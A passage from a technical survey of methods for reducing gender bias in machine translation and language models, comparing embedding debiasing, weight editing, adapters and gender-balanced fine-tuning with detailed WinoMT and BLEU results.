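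Some of the missing correlation came from a mismatch between the tests. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that the association test compared topics such as maths and the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations such as doctor and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, using words from WinoBias both for the association test and for changing the embeddings. The correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the old word lists. Even an embedding with an association score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. For hate speech, the correlations stayed low even with matched words, at 0.33 or less.

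An embedding score can therefore predict bias in a task that depends directly on the same associations, such as linking "she" to "secretary". Choosing a gender in translation is similar, but nobody in these experiments measured the correlation between the score and bias in translation.

Studies of language models disagree in the same way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation between internal and task bias disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same metric for both kinds of bias and finds that biases in a pre-trained model can carry over to the tasks it performs. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) calls the evidence mixed and notes that the early studies used tasks unlike the decisions people now ask language models to make.

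### Debiasing a finished translation model

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tests the effect on translation more directly. The researchers altered the embeddings of OPUS-MT after the model had been trained, so no further training could undo the change. They compared hard debiasing, iterative nullspace projection and LEACE by translating the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences of WinoMT into German, Hebrew and Russian.

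A translation model has several tables of embeddings, and the choice of table mattered a great deal. These are the average accuracies over the three languages, in percent, compared with 48.1% for the original model:

| Table changed | Hard debiasing | Nullspace projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

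LEACE raised accuracy by 5.7 points in the decoder but lowered it by 4.7 in the encoder. Hard debiasing helped slightly in the encoder and not at all in the decoder. The researchers suggest that linear methods work best at the end of the network, after the nonlinear layers, and that hard debiasing behaves differently because it isn't linear. That explanation is doubtful, because hard debiasing also subtracts a linear projection, and only the rescaling afterwards is nonlinear.

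Another problem is that debiasing methods work on whole words, while the model stores word pieces. If "nurse" is a single piece, it has one vector to correct. If an occupation is split into three pieces, no single vector represents it, and each piece also occurs in unrelated words. Debiasing every piece in the vocabulary produced garbled translations. Debiasing only occupations worked better, especially when the researchers left out those that were split:

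| Pieces debiased | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All occupations on a list | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Only occupations stored as one piece | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| Share of occupations stored as one piece | 83 | 65 | 59 |

The researchers link the weak result in Russian to its small share of unsplit occupations. This could plausibly explain why Russian gained less than German, but Hebrew has nearly the same share as Russian and gained 2.8 points, compared with 0.2 for Russian.

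The size of the gains is uncertain because the two sets of figures conflict. The paper describes the accuracy for each language as the best across all methods and tables. With unsplit occupations, these accuracies average 50.5%, but LEACE alone averages 53.8%, and the average of the best results can't be lower than the average for one method. LEACE and hard debiasing lowered BLEU only slightly, while nullspace projection lowered it more.

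Hard debiasing of the encoder changed 184 of the 1,584 Hebrew translations. A manual check showed that the main person's gender went from wrong to right in 32% of these and from right to wrong in 3%. In some of the others, the change affected the wrong person. For example, the translation of "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit" kept the salesperson male but made the auditor female. The paper doesn't count this as a mistake, because the auditor's gender is unknown, but Saunders and colleagues found the same kind of spread from one person to another after fine-tuning.

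Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences can also rise without the system learning anything from the pronouns. A system that followed the stereotype every time would score 0%, but if debiasing made it use the masculine for everyone, it would score about 50%. Ruling this out requires measuring the gap between masculine and feminine forms as well.

### Less knowledge of gender, or more

Savoldi and colleagues consider it debatable whether removing knowledge from a system makes it fairer. The argument against removal is that a system can use evidence such as "her" only if it represents gender somewhere. Removing gender may also remove this evidence, and the system will then fall back on its default.

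The strongest argument for removing gender from embeddings is that the removal can be selective. Hard debiasing takes gender out of "mechanic" but leaves it in "she". If it works as intended, the system loses only a misleading clue and has to rely on the pronoun. Debiasing also has an advantage over tags, since nobody needs to know or record anyone's gender. In a task such as screening CVs, where the output needn't mention gender, there may be no reason for the system to use it.

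A simple model lets us compare the two positions. Suppose the system adds up a score for the feminine form and uses that form if the total is above zero. The masculine default contributes −1, "mechanic" −2, "nurse" +2 and "her" +2.5. These numbers are invented, but their signs follow from the biases described so far.

| Sentence | Original system | Occupation's gender removed | All gender evidence removed |
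|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic packed up her own tools | −0.5, masculine | +1.5, feminine | −1, masculine |
| The mechanic packed up the tools | −3, masculine | −1, masculine | −1, masculine |
| The nurse packed up the tools | +1, feminine | −1, masculine | −1, masculine |

The first sentence is unambiguous, and selective removal corrects its translation. A feminine tag with a weight above 0.5 would also correct it. Removing all the evidence makes the system misgender the mechanic again.

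The other two sentences leave the gender open. In these, removal replaces the stereotype with a uniform masculine default, so the nurse is translated as a man, as the mechanic already was. A tag gives the right form if someone knows the person's gender and otherwise changes nothing. Selective removal is therefore a sensible remedy for stereotypes that override a pronoun, but it can't supply a gender that the source leaves out, and by itself it may reduce the number of women in the translations.

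All of this depends on separating the misleading clue from the evidence. If each word has one fixed vector, a developer can at least try this with a list of words.

### Editing inside a language model

In the inner layers of a language model, a word's vector depends on its context. The vector for "mechanic" can contain both the word's general association with men and the fact that the mechanic in a particular sentence is a woman. A method that erases gender from the vector may remove both.

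It isn't clear what a vector without gender should look like. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, uses LEACE for disease symptoms, because a symptom can be absent. It doesn't use LEACE for gender, because its examples differ in which gender a person has, not whether they have one.

Removing gender more thoroughly can also make word vectors worse at capturing similarity between words. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, which guarantees protection only against linear classifiers, a classifier could still identify gender from GloVe vectors in 96.3% of cases. Methods designed to block nonlinear classifiers reduced this to between 52.7% and 54.0%, close to guessing. But they also lowered the vectors' score on a word similarity test from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58, while LEACE lowered it only to 0.69.

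Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. They edited about a third of the layers in several Llama models and in ALMA-R, a language model tuned for translation. In each of these layers, a feed-forward block multiplies an input vector U by a matrix of weights to produce an output V. Limisiewicz and colleagues replaced the matrix with a new one, P, which minimises

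E‖PU − V‖² subject to Cov(PU, Z) = 0

Here Z is the signal to be erased. The first part keeps the new output as close as possible to the old one on average, and the second makes it uncorrelated with the stereotype. To find Z, the researchers gave the model prompts about 219 occupations, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and looked at what pushed it towards "he" or "she". For translation, the model had to choose between German articles such as "der" and "die".

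They then repeated this with 13 pairs of words that do indicate gender, such as "king" and "queen". The protected version of the method does not change the directions most closely tied to these words. A threshold controls how much it protects.

In English, erasure without protection reduced the influence of stereotypes on Llama 2 13B's choice of pronoun from 0.244 to 0.098. It also halved the influence of real gender, from 0.322 to 0.159. Protection kept the second figure at 0.206, at the price of slightly more stereotyping (0.119). ALMA-R's stereotype gap (ΔS) and gender gap (ΔG) on WinoMT show what this means for translation:

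| ALMA-R | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Erasure without protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Erasure, weak protection | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Erasure, strong protection | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Erasure without protection made the translations less stereotyped, but they favoured men more, especially in Czech. This would happen if the edit also weakened the model's response to "she" and "her", so that it defaulted to masculine forms more often. Weak protection solved the problem in German. In Czech, every edited version still had a larger gap between masculine and feminine forms than the original model.

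The same pattern appeared in Russian when the researchers edited the model using prompts in other languages. The stereotype gap fell from 10.2 to between 1.3 and 7.0, but the gap between masculine and feminine rose from 25.7 to between 31.3 and 33.4. The edits also lowered the quality of translations from English into German and Czech by 0.9 to 1.6 points on COMET, a neural metric.

This is the most direct evidence in the dispute over whether to remove gender information or supply it. It supports both removal as a way to reduce stereotyping and the warning that a system also needs to retain information about gender.

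### Acmite

In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the model to give the same answer whether or not someone had just suggested a stereotype to it. Their method doesn't erase gender from any layer, and it changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system can switch on and off.

Lan and colleagues first used another language model to extract 3,953 stereotypes from two datasets and to write a fair counterpart for each. The stereotype that women lack technical competence, for example, goes with a statement that competence depends on individual skills. For each training task, the model then predicts the same neutral answer three times: from the task C alone, with a stereotype B added, and with the fair counterpart added. Training minimises

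L = L_anchor + λ_MI × L_MI + λ_dir × L_dir

The anchor term keeps the neutral answer probable. L_MI is based on mutual information, which measures how much the stereotype B affects the answer Y:

I(Y; B | C) = average of D_KL[ P(Y | C, B) ‖ P(Y | C) ]

D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If adding the stereotype changes nothing, the mutual information is zero. An already biased model could also have zero mutual information, so L_dir pulls the prediction made with the stereotype towards the one made with its fair counterpart.

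When someone uses the model, a program compares the input with the stored stereotypes and switches the adapter on only if the similarity reaches 0.60.

Lan and colleagues tested three small models in English. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its alternative, and 50% is ideal. BBQ asks questions about people, using texts that either settle the answer or leave it open, in which case the right answer is that it can't be determined. These are the results in percent before and after Acmite:

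| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | BBQ accuracy, answer open | BBQ accuracy, answer settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.06 → 55.63 | 67.45 → 64.39 | 92.37 → 89.54 | 89.42 → 90.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.50 → 56.25 | 67.54 → 67.02 | 91.54 → 91.68 | 86.57 → 86.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44 → 59.38 | 70.68 → 68.06 | 75.00 → 77.01 | 81.21 → 82.55 |

Nearly all the changes are improvements, but they are small, and most of the measured stereotyping remains. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 320 sentence pairs; if the set is that size, the improvements amount to 11, 4 and 13 pairs. Removing the mutual-information term gave Phi-4-mini a slightly better CrowS-Pairs score (55.00) but made most of the other results worse.

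Two other methods that intervene more directly inside the model did worse overall. BiasEdit, which edits selected weights, lowered Phi-4-mini's CrowS-Pairs score to 53.25, but the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 61.3% to 37.7%. DSO, which adjusts the output of attention heads, did little damage but barely changed the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores of Qwen and Llama.

Acmite avoids such damage mainly by keeping its adapter off. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the science questions was 57.5% with the adapter always on and 61.6% with the similarity check, which activated the adapter for only about 1% of the science and maths questions. This doesn't explain why Llama's score on the maths questions fell from 84.2% to 80.9%, since an adapter that is off for about 99% of the questions can't cause a drop of three points. Either the check worked differently for Llama, or the scores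 vary by a few points for other reasons.

Lan and colleagues didn't test translation, and the BBQ results are a poor guide to it. When a text gives no evidence of someone's gender, a model can answer "unknown" to a question in English, but a Spanish translation usually has to specify a gender.

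## Fine-tuning translation systems on gender-balanced data

In balanced fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on gender-balanced data. They don't need to find where the model stores gender.

Bias fine-tuning has a similar name but trains on the less biased data first, whereas fine-tuning in translation starts with the skewed data and ends with the balanced data. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) trained programs to recognise sexist tweets. The programs tended to label harmless sentences such as "You are a good woman" as sexist, because "woman" occurred so often in the sexist examples. The training set had only 18,000 tweets, so the researchers first trained on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, where the bias was much smaller, and then fine-tuned on the sexist tweets. They gave the method its name, which Sun and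 colleagues also use.

To measure the bias, Park and colleagues used 576 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that a program labels as sexist, and the gap adds up how far each gender is from the overall rate:

Gap = |FPR − FPR for men| + |FPR − FPR for women|

They calculated the same gap for sexist sentences that the program missed (false negatives). These are the results for one of their three networks. The first column is the probability that the program ranks a random sexist tweet above a random harmless one:

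| Method | Ranking score on ordinary tweets | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Hard-debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Swapping gendered words in the training data | 0.879 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Bias fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| Debiased embeddings and swapping | 0.873 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

Bias fine-tuning reduced the gaps by 20% to 29%, far less than swapping did. This may be because the model trained on the biased tweets last. The reductions of 90% to 98% in the paper's abstract come from combining swapping with debiased embeddings.

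### Equal numbers of biographies

For *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) extracted English-Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, roughly 27,000 about women and 47,000 about men. They then discarded pairs about men until the numbers were equal, which left 54,000 pairs.

They used these to fine-tune a system trained on two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. A model that trains only on new data tends to lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Costa-jussà and de Jorge therefore also tried mixing the biographies with some or all of the parliamentary data. For comparison, they trained another system on both datasets from the start. BLEU is for news, and the other columns show WinoMT accuracy in percent:

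| Training | BLEU | All sentences | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament only | 26.87 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
| Both datasets from the start | 28.37 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.51 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and 40% of parliament | 28.61 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and all of parliament | 28.68 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 44.5 |

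A system that always used the masculine would score 47%, so the best version is only slightly better. Its accuracy rose by 12.8 points on stereotypical sentences but by only 0.2 points on anti-stereotypical ones, which widened the gap between them from 9.2 points to 21.8. The system used more feminine forms, but mainly for women in jobs that people already associate with women.

Using equal numbers of sentences about women and men can't prevent a model from associating professions with a gender, because the two sets of sentences can still mention professions in different proportions. Suppose a dataset has 50 sentences about women, of whom nine are nurses and one is an engineer, and 50 about men, of whom one is a nurse and nine are engineers. Then 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the engineers are men. A model that learns these proportions will use the feminine for nurses and the masculine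 for engineers. Costa-jussà and de Jorge recognise the problem and suggest giving both genders the same distribution of professions as a next step.

The balance may not have caused the improvement. In the version with the highest WinoMT accuracy, the balanced biographies made up only 2.6% of the fine-tuning data. The system trained on both datasets from the start used the same sentences and scored 2.5 points lower. The two differed in the order of training and in dropout, which was 0.1 in ordinary training and 0.3 in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original, unbalanced biographies would have shown what the balance contributed, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

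### A set of 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, balanced the genders within each occupation. They put 194 occupations into the sentence "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", once with each pronoun, which gave 388 sentences. They used a translation system to draft German, Spanish and Hebrew versions, then corrected the drafts by hand. Only the pronoun indicates the gender, so a model must use it to translate all the sentences correctly.

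Their Spanish data is another example of equal word counts doing little to reduce bias. They trained the Spanish system on ten million sentence pairs from the United Nations, in which masculine words such as "he" and "man" were only 1.1 times as common as feminine ones. Much of this balance came from phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which don't teach a model the feminine forms of occupations. On WinoMT, the system translated 6.3 people as men for each one it translated as a woman.

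Fine-tuning on the 388 sentences took minutes on a single graphics processor. But all the sentences have the same simple structure, and the model quickly became worse at translating anything else. The researchers compared stopping early, when BLEU had fallen by 5% on a separate set of sentences, with training until the model had nearly stopped improving on the 388 sentences. They also tried two ways of limiting the damage, elastic weight consolidation and lattice rescoring. These are the WinoMT accuracies in percent and the BLEU scores on ordinary text:

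| Version | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1 | 42.7 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, no occupations from WinoMT | 71.2 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3 | 40.8 | 68.6 | 26.7 | 65.7 | 22.9 |
| Fine-tuned fully | 85.3 | 36.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 | 72.6 | 22.5 |
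| Elastic weight consolidation | 74.2 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 27.2 | 65.2 | 23.3 |
| Rescoring, no occupations from WinoMT | 68.3 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 27.8 | 56.2 | 23.9 |
| Rescoring, model stopped early | 74.5 | 42.7 | 64.2 | 27.8 | 58.4 | 23.9 |
| Rescoring, fully fine-tuned model | 81.7 | 42.5 | 68.4 | 27.7 | 63.8 | 23.6 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 21 to 25 points, much more than the biographies did. In German, it also reduced the stereotype gap from 13.4 to 6.3, but it lowered BLEU by 6.2 points.

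### Limiting what the model forgets

Elastic weight consolidation lets some of the model's weights change more freely than others. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ × Σ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

θⱼ is the current value of weight j, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased model. Fⱼ is an estimate of the Fisher information, which indicates how much the model's performance on its original data depends on that weight. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the loss if F is 10, but only 0.004 if F is 0.1. The model therefore learns the new sentences mainly by changing weights that matter little for ordinary translation.

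This kept the loss to about half a BLEU point in each language, but the improvement in gender translation was smaller. The trade-off may arise because F comes from the original training data, which is skewed. If a weight contributes both to good translations and to the masculine default, the penalty preserves both.

Lattice rescoring avoids most of the trade-off by using two models. The original model writes the translation, and the fine-tuned model can change only the gender of its words:

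1. The original model translates "the doctor" as "der Arzt".
2. A program adds the other gender forms of each word, so the choices are "der" or "die", followed by "Arzt" or "Ärztin". This network of alternatives is the lattice.
3. The fine-tuned model chooses the most probable combination, given the English sentence.

If V is the set of all the gender variants of the original translation, the result is

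y = argmax P_fine-tuned(y | x), for y in V

The set includes ungrammatical combinations such as "die Arzt", but the fine-tuned model should give them a low probability. Forgetting does little harm because the model no longer has to generate the sentence. In German, rescoring with the fully fine-tuned model kept 85% of the improvement in accuracy and lost only 0.2 BLEU points.

In Hebrew, it kept only 58% of the improvement. Saunders and Byrne attribute this to the weak original system, which they trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs. If that system gets the occupation wrong, changing the gender cannot produce the right word.

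A stable BLEU score also doesn't prove that rescoring leaves ordinary text unharmed, because only 11% to 12% of the training sentences contained a gendered English word and a wrong word ending barely lowers the score.

Rescoring needs only the output of the original system, so it also works on commercial services. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected in 2019. These are the WinoMT accuracies in percent before and after:

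| Service | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google Translate | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

The services were up to 25.5 points apart in German before rescoring and at most 3.6 points afterwards. This makes sense, because the same fine-tuned model then chose the gender for all four. Stereotypes remained stronger in Hebrew, where the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was still 10 to 27 points. Saunders and Byrne didn't measure the effect on the services' general translation quality.

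### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation tries to balance real text, which is more varied than the 388 similar sentences. For every sentence that refers to a man or a woman, a program adds a copy with the gender reversed. For example, it adds "The engineer repaired her car" to match "The engineer repaired his car". Every occupation then occurs equally often with both genders, and so does everything else in the sentence, which equal numbers of biographies of men and women don't achieve.

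In English, a program can do most gender swapping with a list of word pairs such as he/she and brother/sister. Sun and colleagues note that crowd workers typically compile these lists. Languages with grammatical gender are harder, because the program also has to change every article, adjective and verb that agrees with the person. In translation data, it must change the same person's gender in both languages.

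Saunders and Byrne swapped the gendered words in the English sentences and had their original system translate the result. Fine-tuning on the original and swapped sentences together barely affected BLEU, but WinoMT accuracy rose only to 64.0% in German and 52.8% in Spanish, and fell to 48.3% in Hebrew. Fine-tuning on the original sentences alone gave 60.7%, 53.0% and 53.6%, so adding the swapped sentences helped only in German. The German set contained over four million sentence pairs but was much less effective than the 388 sentences.

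This tests the shortcut of translating the swapped sentences with the original system more than it tests counterfactual data augmentation in general. If the original system makes "the doctor" masculine even when the English has "her", the fine-tuned model learns the same mistake from the swapped copy.

### Learning from filtered translations

A program can check such translations before the model learns from them. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *GFST*, built their method, gender-filtered self-training, around this check. Self-training means that a model learns from its own output. The method has five steps:

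1. Train an ordinary translation system.
2. Search a large collection of English text for sentences that have a feminine pronoun and no masculine words, and for sentences with the reverse.
3. Translate these sentences with the system.
4. For the feminine sentences, keep only translations that have at least one grammatically feminine word and no masculine ones. Do the reverse for the masculine sentences.
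5. Keep equal numbers of both, add them to the original data, and train a new system.

The system only has to get the gender right some of the time, because the filter removes most of its mistakes. But the filter also rejects many correct translations, since a German sentence about a woman may contain a masculine word for an object. In French, only 150,000 of 4.2 million feminine sentences remained after filtering. The filter could also favour stereotypes, because a biased system is more likely to get the gender right for a female nurse than for a female mechanic.

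Choubey and colleagues included a control that most of this research lacks, a system with the same amount of randomly chosen self-translated text. They also tried adding only the feminine or only the masculine sentences, and fine-tuning the original system instead of training a new one. These are the WinoMT accuracies in percent:

| System | German | French | Hebrew | Italian | Russian | Average |
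|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.5 | 66.2 | 47.5 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 52.4 |
| Random sentences added | 78.7 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 39.4 | 33.3 | 52.7 |
| Masculine sentences added | 75.5 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| Feminine sentences added | 84.0 | 69.3 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 57.3 |
| Both added | 85.4 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 | 58.8 |
| Original, fine-tuned on both | 83.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 36.1 | 55.9 |

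Adding random or masculine sentences made almost no difference on average, so the improvement came mainly from the feminine sentences, not the extra data. BLEU stayed about the same or rose slightly when the researchers trained new systems. Fine-tuning took less computation but was less effective on average, and it lowered BLEU by 1.1 points in Russian, even though the researchers had mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting. Hard-debiased word embeddings changed the average accuracy by only 0.1 points in the original system and 0.2 points in the new one.

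Adding equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences doesn't balance the whole dataset. The original German data had about 250,000 clearly masculine sentences and 36,000 clearly feminine ones, a ratio of 6.9 to 1. Adding 428,000 of each lowered the ratio only to about 1.5 to 1. This may be why adding only feminine sentences usually did more to close the gap between men and women, even though adding both gave better accuracy.

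The paper measures that gap as the difference in recall, which is the share of men translated as men minus the share of women translated as women. In German, the original system's recall gap was 18.8 points, but its gap in F1 scores, the usual ΔG, was only 0.4. Translating some women and most people called "they" as men lowers a system's masculine precision, which can cancel out its higher masculine recall in the F1 score. The ΔG of zero for Microsoft's German translations in 2019 may have hidden a similar recall gap. Gender-filtered self-training removed the recall gap in German and reduced it in French and Italian, but not in Hebrew or Russian.

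Choubey and colleagues also had speakers of three languages judge 100 WinoMT translations from each system. Accuracy rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian. In Russian it was 80% before and 79% after, so the judges did not confirm the five-point improvement in the automatic score. The judges' Russian scores were also far above the automatic score of 34%. The judges accepted translations that fit either gender, but these made up at most 11% of any set, too few to explain the gap, so the automatic test probably misses many correct Russian translations.

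The method also worked on natural sentences, though less evenly. On the MuST-SHE examples with a gender cue in the text, accuracy for Italian rose from 32.5% to 41.9% for feminine forms and from 58.8% to 61.6% for masculine ones. In French, feminine accuracy rose by 3.4 points and masculine accuracy fell by 1.2.

### Counterfactual sentences from the training data

Another way to avoid the biased translations is to change the gender in the target language directly. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes doing this with short sentences from a system's own training data. Each English sentence must contain exactly one gendered pronoun and one occupation. A program swaps the English pronoun, then changes the occupation and the words that agree with it in the translation, so that "Le soldat allemand est très content" becomes "La soldate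 allemande est très contente". The fine-tuning set contains both versions, with 413 sentence pairs for Spanish and about 1,000 each for French and Italian.

The researchers compared this with Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences. They also tested a simple remedy for forgetting, which was to add 200 to 500 random sentences from the original training data. The table shows WinoMT accuracy in percent and BLEU on the most recent test set for each language:

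| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | French accuracy | French BLEU | Italian accuracy | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 37.0 |
| 388 sentences | 76.8 | 40.3 | 78.2 | 39.0 | 56.8 | 36.2 |
| 388 sentences and random ones | 75.9 | 41.0 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 |
| Counterfactual sentences | 77.2 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 40.1 | 57.3 | 36.8 |
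| All three | 78.8 | 41.3 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 60.2 | 36.9 |

Adding a few hundred random sentences recovered at least half of the lost BLEU in every language, without a special loss function or a second model. The counterfactual sentences caused little forgetting even on their own, probably because they resemble the model's original training data.

The researchers also tried translating the swapped English sentences with their own system, as Saunders and Byrne had done, and got worse results. They suggest that the translations had the same bias they were trying to remove.

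Their method had a different flaw. After fine-tuning on the counterfactual sentences, the French system often translated "she" as "il" ("he"). In one training example, the program had changed "he" to "she" in "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing". In the French translation, it changed the client to "la cliente" but left the pronoun as "il", so the model learned that "she" can mean "il". In other examples, the pronoun referred to someone other than the person whose occupation word the program had changed.

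WinoMT doesn't detect this error because it checks only the gender of the occupation word. In one test sentence, a hairdresser shouts at a driver "because she crashed the car". The system with the best combination of accuracy and BLEU made the driver feminine but then used "il" for her. The test counts this as correct, although the French suggests that a man, not the driver, crashed the car. The system also made the hairdresser feminine. Saunders and colleagues had measured this spread of gender from one person to another after fine-tuning without tags.

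### Whether the templates teach the test

Saunders and Byrne's sentences, like WinoMT's, are artificial and link an occupation to a pronoun. A model fine-tuned on them could therefore score higher on WinoMT by learning its vocabulary or format, without becoming much better at translating real text.

To test whether the improvement came from memorising vocabulary, the researchers made a second set of 388 sentences without any occupation that appears in WinoMT. They replaced the removed sentences with ones such as "The tall woman finished her work". Fine-tuning on this set kept 61% of the early-stopped original model's improvement in German, 76% in Spanish and 36% in Hebrew. Memorising occupations therefore explains some of the improvement, and most of it in Hebrew. The rest must come from something more general, but that could still be a habit of giving every person in a sentence the pronoun's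 gender.

A stronger check is to train on one kind of sentence and test on another. Corral and Saralegi (2022), in *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, did this for translation from Basque to Spanish. Basque pronouns don't show gender, so the study's sentences indicate it with names, as in "Mikel wants to be a nurse", or words such as "woman". They fine-tuned one system on sentences from 27 templates and another on about 84,000 opening sentences from Wikipedia biographies, half about women. They mixed ten times as much ordinary text into the training data, and general translation quality barely changed.

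They tested the systems on new templates about one person, on templates about two people and on real Wikipedia sentences. Some versions also had tags on the names and other gendered words. These are the percentages of women's occupations that each system translated correctly:

| Fine-tuning data | One-person templates | Two-person templates | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 17.7 | 65.8 |
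| Templates | 96.2 | 83.4 | 67.1 |
| Biographies | 20.4 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| Templates with tags, including two-person ones | 96.9 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Biographies with tags | 37.5 | 17.7 | 92.4 |

Each kind of data helped mainly with sentences like those it contained. The templates raised accuracy by 82 points on similar sentences but by only 1.3 points on Wikipedia, which is probably two occupations out of 158. Anyone who tested this system only on templates would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. The biographies hardly helped with the templates.

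The templates transferred so poorly partly because of the format, but also because the system didn't recognise feminine foreign names. These names accounted for most of the remaining gender errors on Wikipedia. When tags supplied the gender, the system trained on templates reached 84.8% there. It had apparently learned to make an occupation agree with a known gender, but not to work out the gender from an unfamiliar name.

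Training on one-person templates without tags also caused more errors in sentences about two people. The share of men whose occupations were translated as feminine rose from 6.2% to 23.7%. Adding tags and two-person templates eliminated these errors, though the test used similar templates and Corral and Saralegi made both changes at once.

They also found that using a single pattern, as Saunders and Byrne had done, is a weakness. With tags, a system trained on a single one-person template and a single two-person template gave the wrong gender to 7.7% of occupations in the one-person test. With ten templates of each kind and the same total number of sentences, this fell to 1.7%.

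The same concern applies to *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), which fine-tuned the encoder-decoder model mBART-50 to translate from languages without gendered pronouns into English. The fine-tuned model scored 87.6% on the paper's test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. But the test's reference translations use the pronoun "one" whenever the source leaves the gender open. For example, after a sentence about a Muslim king and a Christian queen, the expected translation is "One is helpful and kind". The fine-tuned model had been trained on thousands of examples with similar structures, while there was no reason for GPT-4 to use this unusual wording.

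In about 40% of the sentences in the full dataset, the context does determine the pronoun. GPT-4 got 89.3% of these right, which accounts for nearly all of its correct answers, and on the test it did slightly better on them than the fine-tuned model. The large difference in overall score therefore mostly reflects whether a model uses "one". Fine-tuning also made the model's translations of ordinary text worse in all six languages, by 0.14 to 0.21 on COMET.

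### Forgetting in large language models

A large language model may already be able to use a requested gender in its translations, and fine-tuning can remove this ability, which helps against bias. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translations between Spanish and English that were not balanced for gender. They tested whether the model still followed instructions about formality, length and grammatical gender. For gender, they used MT-GenEval sentences and told the model to give the person the opposite gender from the source. This measures whether the model follows a gender instruction, not whether it can determine the right gender without one.

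Fine-tuning improved the translations but lowered the model's average score on general tests such as maths and coding by 11.0 points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this loss to as little as 1.7 points. But it did little to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions about gender or formality, where scores were close to those from ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula for the penalty suggests why. Scholz and colleagues estimated the importance of each weight from a general collection of instructions and responses. If those examples rarely involve choosing a gender in a translation, the weights that control this choice get a low F and can change with little penalty. A developer who runs only general tests wouldn't notice the loss.

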